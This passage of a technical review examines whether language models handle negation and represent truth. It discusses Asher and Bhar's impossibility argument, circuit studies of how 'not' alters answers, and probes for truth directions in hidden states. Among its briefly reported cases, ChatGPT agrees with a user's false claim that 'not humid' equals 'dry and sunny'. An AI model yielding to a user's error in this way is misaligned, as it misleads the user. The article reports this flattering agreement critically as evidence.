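The proof also fits its own definition poorly. Strong hallucination concerns the probability of a single claim, and 0.020 is a possible probability for a bridge being open. It is about right for a bridge that opens for one week each year. Only the pair of numbers is impossible, so condition (i) needs the definition to cover sets of claims. Asher and Bhar do refer informally to a "set of claims". Condition (ii) works with the definition as it stands, because a logical truth has probability 1 under every objective distribution.

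They concede part of this in an appendix, which describes a language with only four sentences: p, "not p", an unrelated q, and "p or not p". A model assigns a probability of 1/4 each to p and q and 0 to "not p", which leaves at most 1/2 for "p or not p". They accept that this model is incoherent even though it affirms no contradiction. If "p or not p" gets the remaining 1/2, it is the most likely string, and it cannot be false.

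They use betting to argue that incoherence matters. Suppose the model sells two tickets. One costs 2 cents and pays €1 if the bridge is open, and the other costs half a cent and pays €1 if it is not. A buyer of both spends 2.5 cents and is certain to collect €1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. This is a good argument against incoherent beliefs, but it works here only if 0.020 is the price at which the model would bet, which again raises the question of what the number measures.

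The conversation with ChatGPT that Asher and Bhar print as evidence doesn't settle this. ChatGPT had to choose between a bet paying $10 if a statement with probability 0.6 was true and one paying $20 if its negation was true. It chose the $20 bet, which has the higher expected payout ($8 against $6). It then wrongly agreed with the user that "not humid" and "dry and sunny" are logically equivalent, a mistake the user had suggested.

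There is better evidence that incoherence matters. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, which requires the probability of an event to equal the weighted average of its probabilities in the possible cases. Persistent violations were a warning sign that the model's answer was wrong. But the size of the violations varied about 4.5-fold across the models, which suggests that incoherence is not a fixed property of language models.

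Dragonevskiy proves that one kind of incoherence is unavoidable under standard training. Suppose half of a training corpus comes from a writer who says that the bridge is open and half from one who says that it is not. The first writes 70% of the formal text and the second writes 70% of the informal text. A model that predicts this corpus perfectly will give a probability of 0.7 that the bridge is open after a formal question and 0.3 after an informal one. Someone who buys a bet on "open" at 0.3 and sells it at 0.7 gains 0.4 per unit whether or not the bridge is open, and more data won't help. But within each style, the probabilities of "open" and "not open" still sum to one, so the incoherence comes from the writers' disagreement rather than from mishandled negation.

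Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict contradictory text need not be coherent, but one further trained to be truthful should be. Their reason is that for any incoherent set of beliefs, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth however the facts turn out.

### Do long chains of reasoning have to fail?

Proposition 2 extends the argument to reasoning. Each step in a chain has a probability below 1, so the probability of the whole chain falls as it grows. Asher and Bhar conclude that some irrelevant string will eventually be more likely than the next valid step, and that the model will "surely hallucinate".

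The product of the word probabilities falls as any string gets longer. Keeling and Street note that 50 words with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 0.000014, but they mention this only to explain why programs store logarithms. Suppose a model has two equally good wordings for every step of a deduction and picks one at random. After 20 steps, any particular chain has a probability of about one in a million, but every possible chain is valid. The reliability of the next step depends on its probability given the steps so far, and the proof doesn't show that this probability has to fall.

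The best case for Proposition 2 is about real mistakes instead of wording. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and the model never catches its errors, only about 37% of 100-step chains will be free of mistakes. This is a serious practical concern, but it depends on the error rate and on whether the model checks its work, and doesn't follow from the model having a distribution over strings.

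Even a perfectly coherent reasoner should lose confidence over a long argument that keeps adding uncertain premises. Dragonevskiy extends a classical result that limits this loss. If each of ten steps relies on one extra premise with probability 0.99, a coherent reasoner's doubt about the conclusion can exceed its doubt about the starting point by at most 0.10. If the extra premises are certain, valid steps add no doubt. *Latent Coherence* also found that persistent incoherence was unrelated to the length of a model's reasoning.

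### Replacing p with 1 − p

Asher and Bhar propose treating "not" as an operation on probabilities rather than as another token. If the model gives an affirmative sentence probability p, their method assigns 1 − p to its negation. Further rules cover combinations, so that "if A then B", for example, becomes "not (A and not B)". The model then needs training only on affirmative sentences, which is convenient because negated ones are relatively rare.

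The rule works only if p is normalized. Applying it to the raw 0.020 for "The bridge is open" would give "The bridge is not open" a probability of 0.980, only because the model assigns most of its probability to other sentences. Applying it to the normalized 0.8 gives a sensible 0.2. Normalizing also removes the contradiction in the proof.

In Asher and Bhar's example, a model gives Paris 0.80, Toulouse 0.15 and Marseille 0.05 as the capital of France. The rule then gives "not Paris" 0.20, "not Toulouse" 0.85 and "not Marseille" 0.95. These sum to 2, which is possible for claims that can be true together but not for next-word probabilities. Asher and Bhar therefore reinterpret the numbers as measuring the set of continuations consistent with each claim.

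They tested the method on three tasks. The simplest used questions such as "Was there a red car?" after a statement that there was or wasn't one. The models were BERT and RoBERTa, older systems that read a whole text at once. After ordinary training on question answering, the large models scored perfectly without the method, while the small models mostly answered "no" to everything. The method matched the large models' results and gave the small models their most consistent performance.

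Before training on this task, BERT's summary vectors for "there was a red car" and "there was no red car" pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.986 and 1. Afterwards, the similarities for BERT-large were between 0.34 and 0.38. Ordinary training had taught the model to represent the two situations differently. Asher and Bhar suggest that having only two possible answers let it approximate negation, but they doubt that this amounts to a full understanding.

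In the second task, the models filled in a missing word in a factual sentence and in its negation. They often gave the same word for both, as in "The 1893 World's Columbian Exposition was not held in Chicago." The table shows how frequently they did this.

| Model | Prompts | Before question-answering training | After it | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 51 | 30 | 17 | 0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 51 | 32 | 10 | 0 |
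| BERT-large | 2,926 | 970 | 814 | 0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 2,926 | 1,038 | 743 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the method, which reverses the order of the five most likely words for the affirmative sentence, so the top word can't stay first. Avoiding a repetition also doesn't guarantee a true or useful sentence. "Philadelphia" is a correct replacement for "Chicago", but another result was "Warsaw is not the most diverse suburb in Poland."

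The third task was to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis when either or both contain a negation. On one dataset, the remedy raised Llama 2 7B's overall accuracy from 71% to 80%. On another it rose from 43% to 72%, with the largest gains on negated premises, where Llama alone had scored only 11% to 12%. After Llama had further training on affirmative examples, the remedy still raised accuracy on the second dataset from 46% to 73%. (The introduction to the paper advertises a 91% improvement on one dataset, but a rise from 43% to 72% is a relative gain of about 67%.)

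Some of this improvement may be due to human annotators, because the remedy used their markings of which part of each premise the "not" applied to. When given correct answers for the affirmative sentences, the method reached 94% on the first dataset with the markings and 85% without them. Correcting the logic also did little for answers that rested on false steps. The rules could repair about 12% of Llama's reasoning chains, but the scores didn't go up. The experiments show that these models handled negation badly and that a simple rule helps, but they don't test whether the failure was inevitable.

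### A model without propositions

Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, gives a more general explanation that doesn't treat negation as a special case. It argues that language models hallucinate because they represent the meanings of tokens, while only propositions can be true or false. Mácha calls this the "truth representation problem" and separates it from the "truth source problem", which is that training text doesn't come with reliable labels for what is true. Perfectly accurate training text would solve only the truth source problem. Bouyamourn (2023) is closer to that second problem, arguing that standard training doesn't identify which sentences are true, so a model cannot use that information when it generates new ones.

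Mácha's argument has three steps. To avoid hallucinating, a model must produce only truths. To do that reliably, it must represent truth. To represent truth, it must represent propositions, since propositions are the things that are true. Mácha requires each proposition to be a separate unit with a truth value or a probability of being true. The unit must be able to change without affecting other units, and training or design must connect it to the facts.

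The requirement of separate units is the hardest to justify. Mácha accepts that models store individual facts but objects that each one is spread over many vectors, citing an experiment in which researchers corrected a model's answer about the capital of Namibia and thereby made it less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia. The experiment shows that facts are hard to edit separately, but not that the model can't distinguish true claims from false ones. A compressed encyclopedia also spreads its sentences across shared data, so careless editing can garble several at once, yet every sentence can be recovered from the unedited file.

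Mácha also argues that model output is too unreliable for us to attribute beliefs to the system, since we can interpret a speaker only if we consider most of what they say true. This argument depends on how often models are right, and "massive falsity" is a poor description of what GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have learned, since they encode at least 95% of a large sample of Wikipedia facts. Mácha proposes a model with a dedicated vector for each basic proposition as a solution, but acknowledges that this is speculative.

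### What hidden states should look like if the critics are right

If "not" is only one more token in the mixture, as Asher and Bhar hold, it should change the hidden states without reversing how they represent truth. A probe trained to separate true affirmative sentences from false ones would then give "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" similar scores. If a model has instead learned its own version of 1 − p, the two scores should fall on opposite sides of the probe's decision boundary, and disabling the components that perform the reversal should make the model answer as if the "not" were missing.

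Mácha's thesis makes different predictions depending on how we read it. If it means only that propositions lack separate units, then editing one fact should disturb others, but a signal for truth shared by many statements could still exist. If it means that truth and falsity play no part in what a model generates, then any internal difference between true statements such as "Vulcan does not exist" and false ones such as "Neptune does not exist" should disappear once we control for how plausible the wording is. If a difference remains, altering it should at least leave the model's answers unchanged.

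## What happens inside a model when it reads "not"?

Early language models tended to complete a negated sentence with the same word as the affirmative one. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) tested BERT and other models on 42,867 negated fill-in-the-blank sentences. The larger version of BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and its top prediction for "A beagle is not a type of ___" was "dog". *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) found BERT similarly insensitive to negation in sentences from psychology experiments, such as "A robin is not a ___". Kassner and Schütze also showed that BERT could learn to handle negation. They trained a copy on artificial sentences built from 200 subjects and 20 adjectives, then trained it further to label such sentences as true or false. It labelled every unseen sentence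 correctly, including the negated ones.

### How often newer models repeat their answers

For *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built 105,048 pairs of prompts from six existing benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks cover factual questions, two cover reasoning over supplied text, and two cover questions about images. Each pair has an ordinary question, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and the same question with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" added. They tested eight models on about half of the pairs.

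When a model answered the ordinary question correctly, Yoon and colleagues checked whether it gave the same answer to the negated one. The table shows the results in percent. The last column is the share of changed answers that were of the right type, such as a city for a question about a capital.

| Model | Correct on ordinary questions | Repeated under negation | Changed answers of the right type |
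|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 71.1 | 87.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6 | 60.9 | 94.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4 | 54.0 | 93.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 52.6 | 96.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 52.0 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2 | 47.1 | 96.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 39.7 | 95.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8 | 37.4 | 97.8 |

The Gemma models repeated themselves less as they got larger, and the largest did slightly better than either commercial model, GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5. The kind of question also mattered. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated 26% of its correct answers on one of the image benchmarks and 65% on one of the reasoning benchmarks. (GPT-5.6 Luna judged all the answers, including its own, but it agreed with human judges on 98% of a sample of decisions about repetition.)

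After a question was negated, the six open models were more likely to repeat their original answer if they had assigned it a higher probability. One might expect the opposite, since someone who is sure that Madrid is the capital of Spain can easily avoid saying so. Models also tended to give certain answers to negated questions. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that allowed a comparison, the model was more likely to repeat its original answer when it was one of these.

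### Following "not" through a question about Spain

Yoon and colleagues studied how a model switches to a different answer when a question is negated. They looked at cases in which it succeeded, mostly in Gemma 3 12B. For example, a model might answer "Madrid" to "What is the capital of Spain?" and "Paris" to "What is not the capital of Spain?"

They first traced how "not" affects the final position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They replaced what attention carried between two positions with what it had carried for the ordinary question, and measured how far this moved the model's preference from "Paris" back toward "Madrid". Replacing what attention carried directly from "not" to the final position moved the preference only 1.3% of the way back. The shift was 15.1% for attention from "not" to "the capital of" in layers 8 to 11, and 21.9% for attention from "the capital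 of" to the final position in layers 22 to 25. This suggests that "not" first changes how the model represents the words it applies to, and that those representations then affect the answer.

By the middle layers, "not" has much the same effect on the final position whatever the question is about. For each pair of prompts, Yoon and colleagues subtracted the hidden state for the ordinary question from the state for the negated one. They call the average of these differences, d, the negation signal. At layer 22, the individual differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to d, where 1 would mean they all pointed the same way. Subtracting d from the hidden state for the negated question restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The signal is nearly the same for questions about colours and occupations, so it can't stand for a particular answer such as "Paris". It seems to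 be a general instruction that later layers turn into an answer.

The later layers do this partly by weakening retrieval of the original answer. Each layer has several attention heads, which each compute their own attention weights. One head in layer 31 gave 36% of its attention to tokens such as "Spain" in the ordinary questions but only 9% in the negated ones. Other heads attended more to "the capital of", which raised the scores of cities in general. A small group of MLP neurons favoured particular cities, such as Paris.

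Those neurons favoured similar candidates whatever the original answer was. The model therefore seems to weaken its retrieval of Madrid and default to a city it tends to give anyway, rather than search for a city that isn't Madrid. If that default is Paris, the model should do badly on "What is not the capital of France?" This fits the finding that it repeats the original answer more often when that answer is also its default.

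Resetting five of the heads and 256 of the neurons to their values for the ordinary question moved the preference 35% of the way back to the original answer, compared with 2% for random sets of the same size. "Promotion" is a slightly misleading name for what the neurons do, because the alternative gained on the original answer mainly by losing less probability. Doubling the change that "not" made to these neurons typically cut the original answer's probability by a factor of nearly 4,000 and the alternative's by a factor of about three.

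The evidence for a shared signal is weaker outside the Gemma family. Subtracting the signal raised the share of original answers from 14% to 40% in Gemma 3 4B, but only from 1% to 12% in Qwen3.5 9B, and it made no difference in Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama test did not use the most responsive layer, so the effect there may be larger.

### Why the correction falls short

When Gemma 3 12B repeated its answer, the same changes occurred but were smaller. The layer 31 head's attention to tokens such as "Spain" fell from 38% to 17%, rather than from 36% to 9%.

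Yoon and colleagues then tried to fix 606 of these failures by strengthening the changes. Removing what five retrieval heads contributed from the answer tokens fixed 5% of them. Doubling the neurons' changes fixed 41%, and doing both fixed 42%. So a stronger correction can overturn a repeated answer, but it did so in fewer than half of these cases.

They suggest that the correction is sometimes too weak to overcome the model's support for the original answer, which would account for the link with confidence. But when they measured how much the retrieval heads supported the original answer in ordinary questions, that support was no greater for the failures than for the successes in any of the four models they examined. The extra confidence must come from somewhere else, or something else may cause both the confidence and the repetition.

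### Training for a larger correction

Yoon and colleagues used this diagnosis to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training. It takes the change that "not" already makes to the model's scores and multiplies it by a number β, which is at least 1:

target scores = ordinary scores + β × (negated scores − ordinary scores)

Suppose that Madrid scores 10 and Paris 7 on the ordinary question, and that adding "not" changes these scores to 9 and 8. Madrid still scores higher, so the model gives the same answer. Multiplying the changes of −1 and +1 by β = 3 gives target scores of 7 for Madrid and 10 for Paris. β is the smallest value for which some alternative beats Madrid by as much as Madrid beat its closest rival on the ordinary question, which is 3 points here, so a more confident original answer needs a larger correction. The model then learns to match the probabilities that these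 targets imply, with a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary questions.

Before training on one of the factual benchmarks, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer to 58.1% of that benchmark's questions when they were negated. After training, it did so for 96.6%. On the other five benchmarks, the rate rose from 46.9% to 85.0%. Over 97% of the changed answers were still of the right type, and the model's average score on four general tests fell only slightly, from 78.0% to 77.7%.

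Simpler methods had worse side effects. Training the model on specific alternative answers worked about as well by the main measure, but the model learned to repeat a few answers. When the answer it repeated most was also the original one, it did worse than before training. Another standard method, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another, eliminated repetition on the training benchmark, but only 43% of the new answers were of the right type. The rate of changed answers is therefore not enough to judge a method, since a model that always answered "Paris" would score very well on it.

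### An animal that is not an amphibian

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic view of what happens inside models in *How Language Models Process Negation*, using sentences rather than questions. They wrote 162 pairs of prompts in four formats each, 648 in total. A typical pair is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". For each pair, they chose one answer that fits the affirmative prompt, such as "frog", and one that fits the negated prompt, such as "dog".

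They scored six base models in two ways. A model was accurate on the negated prompt if "dog" scored higher than "frog". It was sensitive to negation if "dog" scored better relative to "frog" on the negated prompt than on the affirmative one. Suppose "frog" leads by 6 points after "indeed" and by 1 point after "not". The model is sensitive, because the lead has shrunk, but it still gets the negated prompt wrong.

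The table gives the results in percent. The last column shows accuracy on negated prompts after Zhou and colleagues disabled some of the later attention.

| Model | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity | Accuracy, negated, with late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
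| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

Sensitivity is a lenient measure because it counts a tiny shift as much as a large one. The word "indeed" may also inflate it by making "frog" more likely in the affirmative prompt. Even so, if models ignored "not", their predictions would be unlikely to shift in the right direction more than 95% of the time.

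Zhou and colleagues attribute the wrong answers to "shortcut" attention heads in the middle and later layers, which promote words that often occur near "amphibian", regardless of "not". To disable these heads, they let the final position attend only to itself and the first token, which carries no content, from a chosen layer onward. The model could then no longer retrieve "frog" from "amphibian" in those layers. Accuracy rose by 8 to 21 percentage points.

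The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the best layer for each model was chosen using these same prompts. About a third of the answers were still wrong, and shortcuts in the disabled layers can't explain those errors. But the result means a model can get partway to a correct answer and then lose it in later layers.

The bias toward "frog" seems to arise early in training. In copies of OLMo 2 saved during training, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply at first, then partly recovered. This suggests that the models learn to associate "amphibian" with "frog" before they learn to override that association, so an accuracy near 50% may not mean they are guessing.

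### Suppressing "amphibian" or building "not an amphibian"

The word "not" can apply to anything, so it doesn't make any particular answer more likely. A model therefore can't arrive at "dog" just by adding the separate effects of "not" and "amphibian" on the scores of possible answers. Zhou and colleagues considered two ways it might do so. In suppression, the model could raise the scores of animals in general and lower those of amphibians. In construction, it could build a representation of "not an amphibian" that points toward mammals, for example, and use that to raise the score of "dog".

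Both begin with information about "not" moving to the word "amphibian". By layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could use the state at the end of a phrase such as "amphibian" to tell almost perfectly whether the phrase was negated. Attention around layer 14 then carries information to the final position, and disabling that attention sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts.

Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to translate the output of this attention into words. The output promoted "solid" for "not a gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for places not near the ocean. Another language model then searched the ten most promoted words in each of nine layers. In over 80% of the prompts, it found at least one word in at least one layer that expressed the negated idea. The same search among the most suppressed words found the original idea in just over 30% of prompts.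 Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models both suppress the original idea and construct the negated one, but rely more on construction.

However, the comparison may favour construction. A related word could appear by chance among ninety, so it would help to know how often "solid" appears when the prompt contains "indeed a gas". The logit lens may also be worse at showing suppression than promotion, because the scores of many gases could fall slightly without any of them reaching the ten lowest.

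Some independent evidence supports construction in the later layers. When the prompt asked for operating systems that are not open source, one sparse autoencoder latent promoted "Windows" and ".exe". But the researchers inspected about 20 prompts by hand and found interpretable latents like this for only eight.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

In both accounts, "not" first affects the words it applies to, and the result reaches the final position in the middle layers. In both, the model also weakens the original answer while strengthening others.

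The two studies differ on what the model computes before it answers. Zhou and colleagues find that the amphibian prompt produces a representation that depends on the negated phrase, so "not a gas" and "not in Asia" lead to different words. Yoon and colleagues find that the question about Spain produces a signal that is almost the same for every question, and the model then falls back on a default answer.

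The difference could come from the tasks. Most things that aren't gases are solids or liquids, so a model can represent "not a gas" with familiar concepts. But no familiar concept covers every city other than Madrid, so a model can construct little more than "some other city", which fits any of them. Running both sets of interventions on both sets of prompts in the same model would be a good test.

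The explanations of failure are also similar. Yoon and colleagues attribute it to a correction that is too weak, while Zhou and colleagues attribute it to later heads that outweigh a good correction. In both accounts, the original answer has more influence on the output than the correction does. The remedies differ, though. Disabling the shortcut heads should be enough if the correction is sound, but if the model tends to fall back on the answer it should avoid, it needs a better way of choosing alternatives.

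*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) also points to the middle of the network. Using 12,000 sentence pairs, it traces the effect of negation in GPT-2 Small mainly to attention heads in layers 4 to 6 of 12. However, its scoring is hard to interpret. It compares the probability of the same target word after an affirmative opening and after a negated one, and counts a failure if "not" makes the word less likely. But "not" should make the word less likely if the word completes the true affirmative sentence, as "France" does after "Paris is the capital of". On that reading, the 100% failure rate for capitals means the model responded to "not" correctly every time. Disabling the heads also had opposite effects on the paper's own sentences and on more natural ones, where the change was tiny (from 0.762 to 0.755).

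### Is "What is not the capital of Spain?" a fair question?

People rarely ask what something is not, and almost anything would be a correct answer. Ettinger didn't score BERT's accuracy on sentences like "A robin is not a ___" because too many words fit. Kassner and Schütze found that models sometimes completed "The capital of X is not ___" with "listed", "known" or "mentioned" instead of a city. They considered this appropriate, because people write that a capital is not listed or known more often than they write that it is not Paris.

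A reader might also suspect that "not" is a typo for "now", in which case "Madrid" would be a helpful answer to a question about the capital of Spain. Yoon and colleagues removed 17% of their negated questions for bad grammar, ambiguity or a change of meaning, but they told the judge not to penalise questions for being unusual.

Even people don't adjust to "not" immediately. Ettinger took the robin sentences from an experiment that measured the N400, an electrical response in the brain about 400 milliseconds after a word. The response suggested that people expected "bird" after both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a", although "bird" makes the second sentence false. A model that completes the second sentence with "bird" has made an association that people's brains also make at first.

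Most of the failures are still errors despite these objections. "By no means" is hard to mistake for a slip, and "Madrid" is false as a literal answer. "An animal that is not an amphibian" is an ordinary phrase, and the base models did poorly on it too. So the question about Spain is a fair test of whether a model can apply "not" literally. But it is a poor guide to how often users get a repeated answer, because they are more likely to ask for a European capital other than Madrid.

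### Judging a statement that contains "not"

When a model has to judge a negated statement rather than complete one, there is a definite answer. Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, built a test of this kind, called NegHalu, by having GPT-4o add a single "not" to statements from existing hallucination-detection tests, reversing whether each was true. They kept 1,950 statements after checking. Models then had to decide whether each one contained a hallucination.

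Three older open models did worse on the negated statements in 17 of 18 comparisons. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on dialogue fell from 78% to 45%. In one part of the test, Mistral 7B called nearly every negated statement a hallucination. It flagged 578 of about 600 that contained hallucinations, but cleared only 39 of about 600 that didn't. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning didn't help reliably.

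Some of these judgments may be reasonable. "The capital of New Zealand is not Canberra" is true, but a judge might mark it down because it doesn't answer someone who asked for the capital. This explanation applies less to sentences from biographies, where accuracy also fell.

Seo and colleagues applied the logit lens to the models and found only small differences between affirmative and negated inputs. They take this to fit Asher and Bhar's view that a model treats "not" as a token rather than as a logical operator. But two internal states can represent negation differently and still give similar readouts.

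### Two sentences and a product

*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that some models combine "not" with the rest of a sentence. Each prompt contains one or three assumptions, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". The model has to answer T if the assumptions imply the claim, F if they contradict it, and U if they do neither.

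They propose that models solve this with a simple rule. Under this rule, an affirmative sentence has a polarity of +1 and a negated one has a polarity of −1. If the assumption and the claim describe the same event, the model multiplies their polarities. A product of +1 means the claim is true, and −1 means it is false. If they describe different events, the result is 0, which means unknown. In the example, −1 × +1 = −1, so the claim is false. If both sentences contained "did not", the product would be +1 and the claim would be true.

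Of seven open models, three got more than 85% right on every test of this behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B answered T almost every time. Since all seven are roughly the same size, the failures reflect particular models more than limits on what a language model of that size can learn.

Doan and colleagues then looked for the product inside two of the successful models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. They searched for a small part of the hidden state that they could copy from one prompt to another to change the answer as the rule predicts. In Qwen3-8B, copying this part reversed the answer 99.9% of the time when it came from a prompt with the opposite product, and left the answer unchanged 98% of the time when the product was the same. The researchers had found this part using only "did not", but it also worked for "never" and even for "failed to", which contains no negation word.

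Another part of the state showed whether the two events matched. When the answer was "unknown", changing both parts together made Qwen3-8B give the intended true or false answer at least 92% of the time. Changing either part alone did so less than 3% of the time.

The part that carries the product worked reliably only when copied from a prompt in which the events matched, so it may not mean the same thing in other prompts. The rule also can't handle "No one visited PlaceA", which contradicts "John visited PlaceA" even though the subjects differ. On a set of 620 more natural examples, Qwen3-8B answered 80% correctly and Phi-4 Mini 55%, but copying the part still pushed the choice between true and false in the intended direction 84% to 95% of the time.

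### What this does to the strong claim

The evidence supports the weak claim, that models encode negation unreliably. Errors are common across many kinds of prompt, including in commercial models from 2026. But error rates vary widely between models, and Yoon and colleagues greatly reduced them through training alone.

The negation signal shows only that a model has detected "not" and that this affects its answer. These could both be true even if the strong claim is right that no transformer can encode in its hidden states that a fact does not hold.

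The representations that Zhou and colleagues found go further, because they combine "not" with what it applies to. But a model that turns "not a gas" into "solid" replaces a denial with a different affirmative idea, and leaves out liquids. The fallback from Madrid to Paris is also a replacement. Neither method would help much with the question about Vulcan's year, which needs a denial rather than a different number.

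The product found by Doan and colleagues is the main difficulty for the strong view that "not" is only one more token in the mixture. It groups pairs of sentences by whether they agree, not by whether they contain "not", and changing it reverses the model's answers. It also isn't just an early form of the letter F, because the researchers found it at the last word of the claim, before the instruction to choose between T, F and U. Attention reaches only backward, so the model had computed that the claim conflicted with the assumption before it processed that instruction.

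A defender of the strong claim can reply that the model compared two sentences in its prompt, and that a conflict between sentences is different from a statement being false about the world. Canberra is not the capital of New Zealand, whether or not the prompt mentions it. To answer this objection, researchers need to test the model on statements it can check only against what it learned in training.

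## Do hidden states mark a statement as false?

To test whether a model can recognize a false statement using only what it learned in training, researchers usually look for a direction in the space of its hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. This is called a truth direction.

### Finding a truth direction

The simplest method uses only averages of the hidden states at the full stop that ends each labelled statement. Because the last token is always the same, these states can differ only through what attention has carried there from earlier words. The truth direction is the average state for the true statements minus the average for the false ones:

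t = mean(true) − mean(false)

A new statement counts as true if its hidden state, minus the overall average, has a positive dot product with t. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that in larger models this method works about as well as logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe.

In an early success, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network to classify sentences as true or false from the hidden states of OPT-6.7B or Llama 2 7B (*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*). They assembled 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts, and always tested the network on a topic it hadn't been trained on. Its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model. Asking OPT directly, with a few worked examples, gave only about 54%.

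### Why "not" is the critical test

Nearly all of those sentences were affirmative, and in affirmative sentences truth tends to correlate with other properties. "Paris is in France" is true, but it is also a likely string of words that pairs two names often found together. A probe could therefore score well by detecting familiar pairings instead of truth. Adding "not" separates these two explanations, because "Paris is not in France" keeps the familiar pairing but is false.

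Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a sentence's truth and its log probability under Llama 2 70B. The correlation was 0.85 for sentences about cities and −0.63 for their negations. For sentences about the meanings of Spanish words, it was 0.95, and −0.89 for their negations. A probe that detects likely text will therefore get most of the negated sentences wrong.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe for LLaMA 30B. At the last layer, the probe classified 82.6% of the scientific facts correctly but only 40.8% of the negated ones, which is worse than guessing. After they added the affirmative versions of the same facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose to between 53% and 60%, depending on the layer.

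They also tried contrast-consistent search, a method that doesn't use truth labels. It trains a probe to give a sentence and its negation probabilities that sum to about 1, with neither close to one half. The probes met both conditions but were only 50% to 57% accurate. Most had learned to detect "not", since giving every affirmative sentence 1 and every negated sentence 0 satisfies both conditions perfectly.

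More varied training data can keep a probe from using "not" as a shortcut, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that other shortcuts will remain. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they can label with confidence, and most of those are also widely believed and easy to look up. The probe might learn to detect any of these properties instead of truth.

### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why probes trained on affirmative sentences fail on negated ones. Such a probe finds a mixture of two directions, only one of which works for both kinds of sentence.

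Write AT, AF, NT and NF for the average hidden states of affirmative-true, affirmative-false, negated-true and negated-false statements. Each kind of sentence has its own truth direction:

t_A = AT − AF

t_N = NT − NF

Their sum is the general truth direction, and their difference is the polarity-dependent one:

t_G = t_A + t_N

t_P = t_A − t_N

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers and the four averages are (1, 2), (−1, −2), (1, −2) and (−1, 2). Then t_A is (2, 4) and t_N is (2, −4), so t_G is (4, 0) and t_P is (0, 8). The table gives the dot product of each state with three of these directions.

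| Statement | State | Score on t_A | Score on t_G | Score on t_P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −10 | −4 | −16 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −6 | 4 | −16 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 6 | −4 | 16 |

The probe trained only on affirmative sentences, t_A, gets both affirmative sentences right and both negated sentences wrong. For example, its score for "Paris is not in Japan" is 2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −6. The general direction gets all four right.

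The polarity-dependent direction groups the two sentences about France together because it tracks whether Paris is in the country named, regardless of "not". Its name is therefore a little misleading. The general direction has to combine that information with whether the sentence contains "not", so it carries something like the product that Doan and colleagues found, but for a single sentence that the model checks against its own knowledge.

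The formulas also show when an affirmative probe will fail:

t_A · t_N = (‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²) / 4

If t_P is longer than t_G, this is negative, and the probe tends to score false negated statements above true ones. In the example it is (16 − 64)/4 = −12. A model can therefore have a perfect general truth direction while a probe trained on affirmative sentences gets every negated sentence wrong.

Bürger and colleagues found both directions in Llama 3 8B at layer 12 of 32, and the same structure in Gemma 7B and Llama 2 13B. They trained on five topics and tested on a sixth. The general direction was accurate for both affirmative and negated sentences, while the polarity-dependent one was accurate for affirmative sentences but almost always wrong for negated ones. A classifier built on the general direction reached 94% accuracy on held-out topics. Logistic regression did just as well when trained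 on the same mixture of affirmative and negated sentences, so most of the improvement on negation probably came from the training data. On sentences joined by "and" or "or", which neither method had been trained on, the new classifier reached 75% and logistic regression 70%.

### Where in the model the two directions separate

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether every model has a consistent truth direction. They trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on negated versions of the same facts. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one gets 0.

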